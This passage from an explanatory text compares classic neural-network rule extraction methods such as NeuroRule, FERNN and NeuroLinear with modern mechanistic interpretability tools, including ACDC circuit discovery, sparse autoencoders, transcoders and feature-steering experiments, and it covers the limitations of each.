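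Finding a "circuit", the set of components responsible for a behaviour, closely resembles pruning. Sawant and Krejčí describe ACDC, a program that works back from a model's output and replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from an altered text. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the connection. NeuroRule's deletion test served the same purpose but used the weights to bound how much the output could change. Like FERNN, ACDC doesn't retrain the network after removing connections.

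The results of ACDC and similar methods also depend on the chosen examples, as the thresholds in Chi2 and FERNN do. In a task where the model had to produce a year later than the one in the text, the circuit found changed substantially depending on whether the altered text used a year ending in 00 or 01.

The most important technical difference is that NeuroLinear and FERNN used conditions on individual hidden units, while current methods usually learn a new set of features first and describe those. This helps when concepts are spread over many units, but it adds another approximation. An autoencoder may split one concept into several features or merge several concepts into one feature, and rules about its features can't correct that.

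Current work also relies more on experiments that change the network's internal state. The older methods mostly checked whether the extracted rules and the network gave the same answers. Researchers can now strengthen a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. For example, when they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote as if it were the bridge. Such an experiment can show that a feature affects the output, which can't be shown just by checking that the rules and the network agree.

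Sawant and Krejčí argue that rule extraction often summarises a model's decision boundary, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims to identify the algorithm the model uses. They illustrate the latter with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …", which GPT-2 small completes using a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others keep the model from attending to it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. The rule "choose the name that occurs only once" would predict the same answer without revealing any of these steps.

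This contrast fits ECLAIRE and NeSyFOLD well but is overstated for methods that start from the weights. NN2Rules derives every unit's behaviour exactly, and NeuroLinear's inequalities are the actual conditions under which the pruned network's hidden units cross a threshold. These methods lose information about the mechanism only when they merge the conditions into rules from inputs to classes. Keeping the intermediate rules would preserve more of that information but make the description longer.

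The newer tools do not always recover the mechanism either. A transcoder is a network that approximates one layer of a model using more readable features. Sawant and Krejčí warn that it can predict the layer's output accurately while computing it differently, and may then fail on unfamiliar data. They also point out that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial problems, and that the largest models may need dictionaries of tens or hundreds of millions of features.
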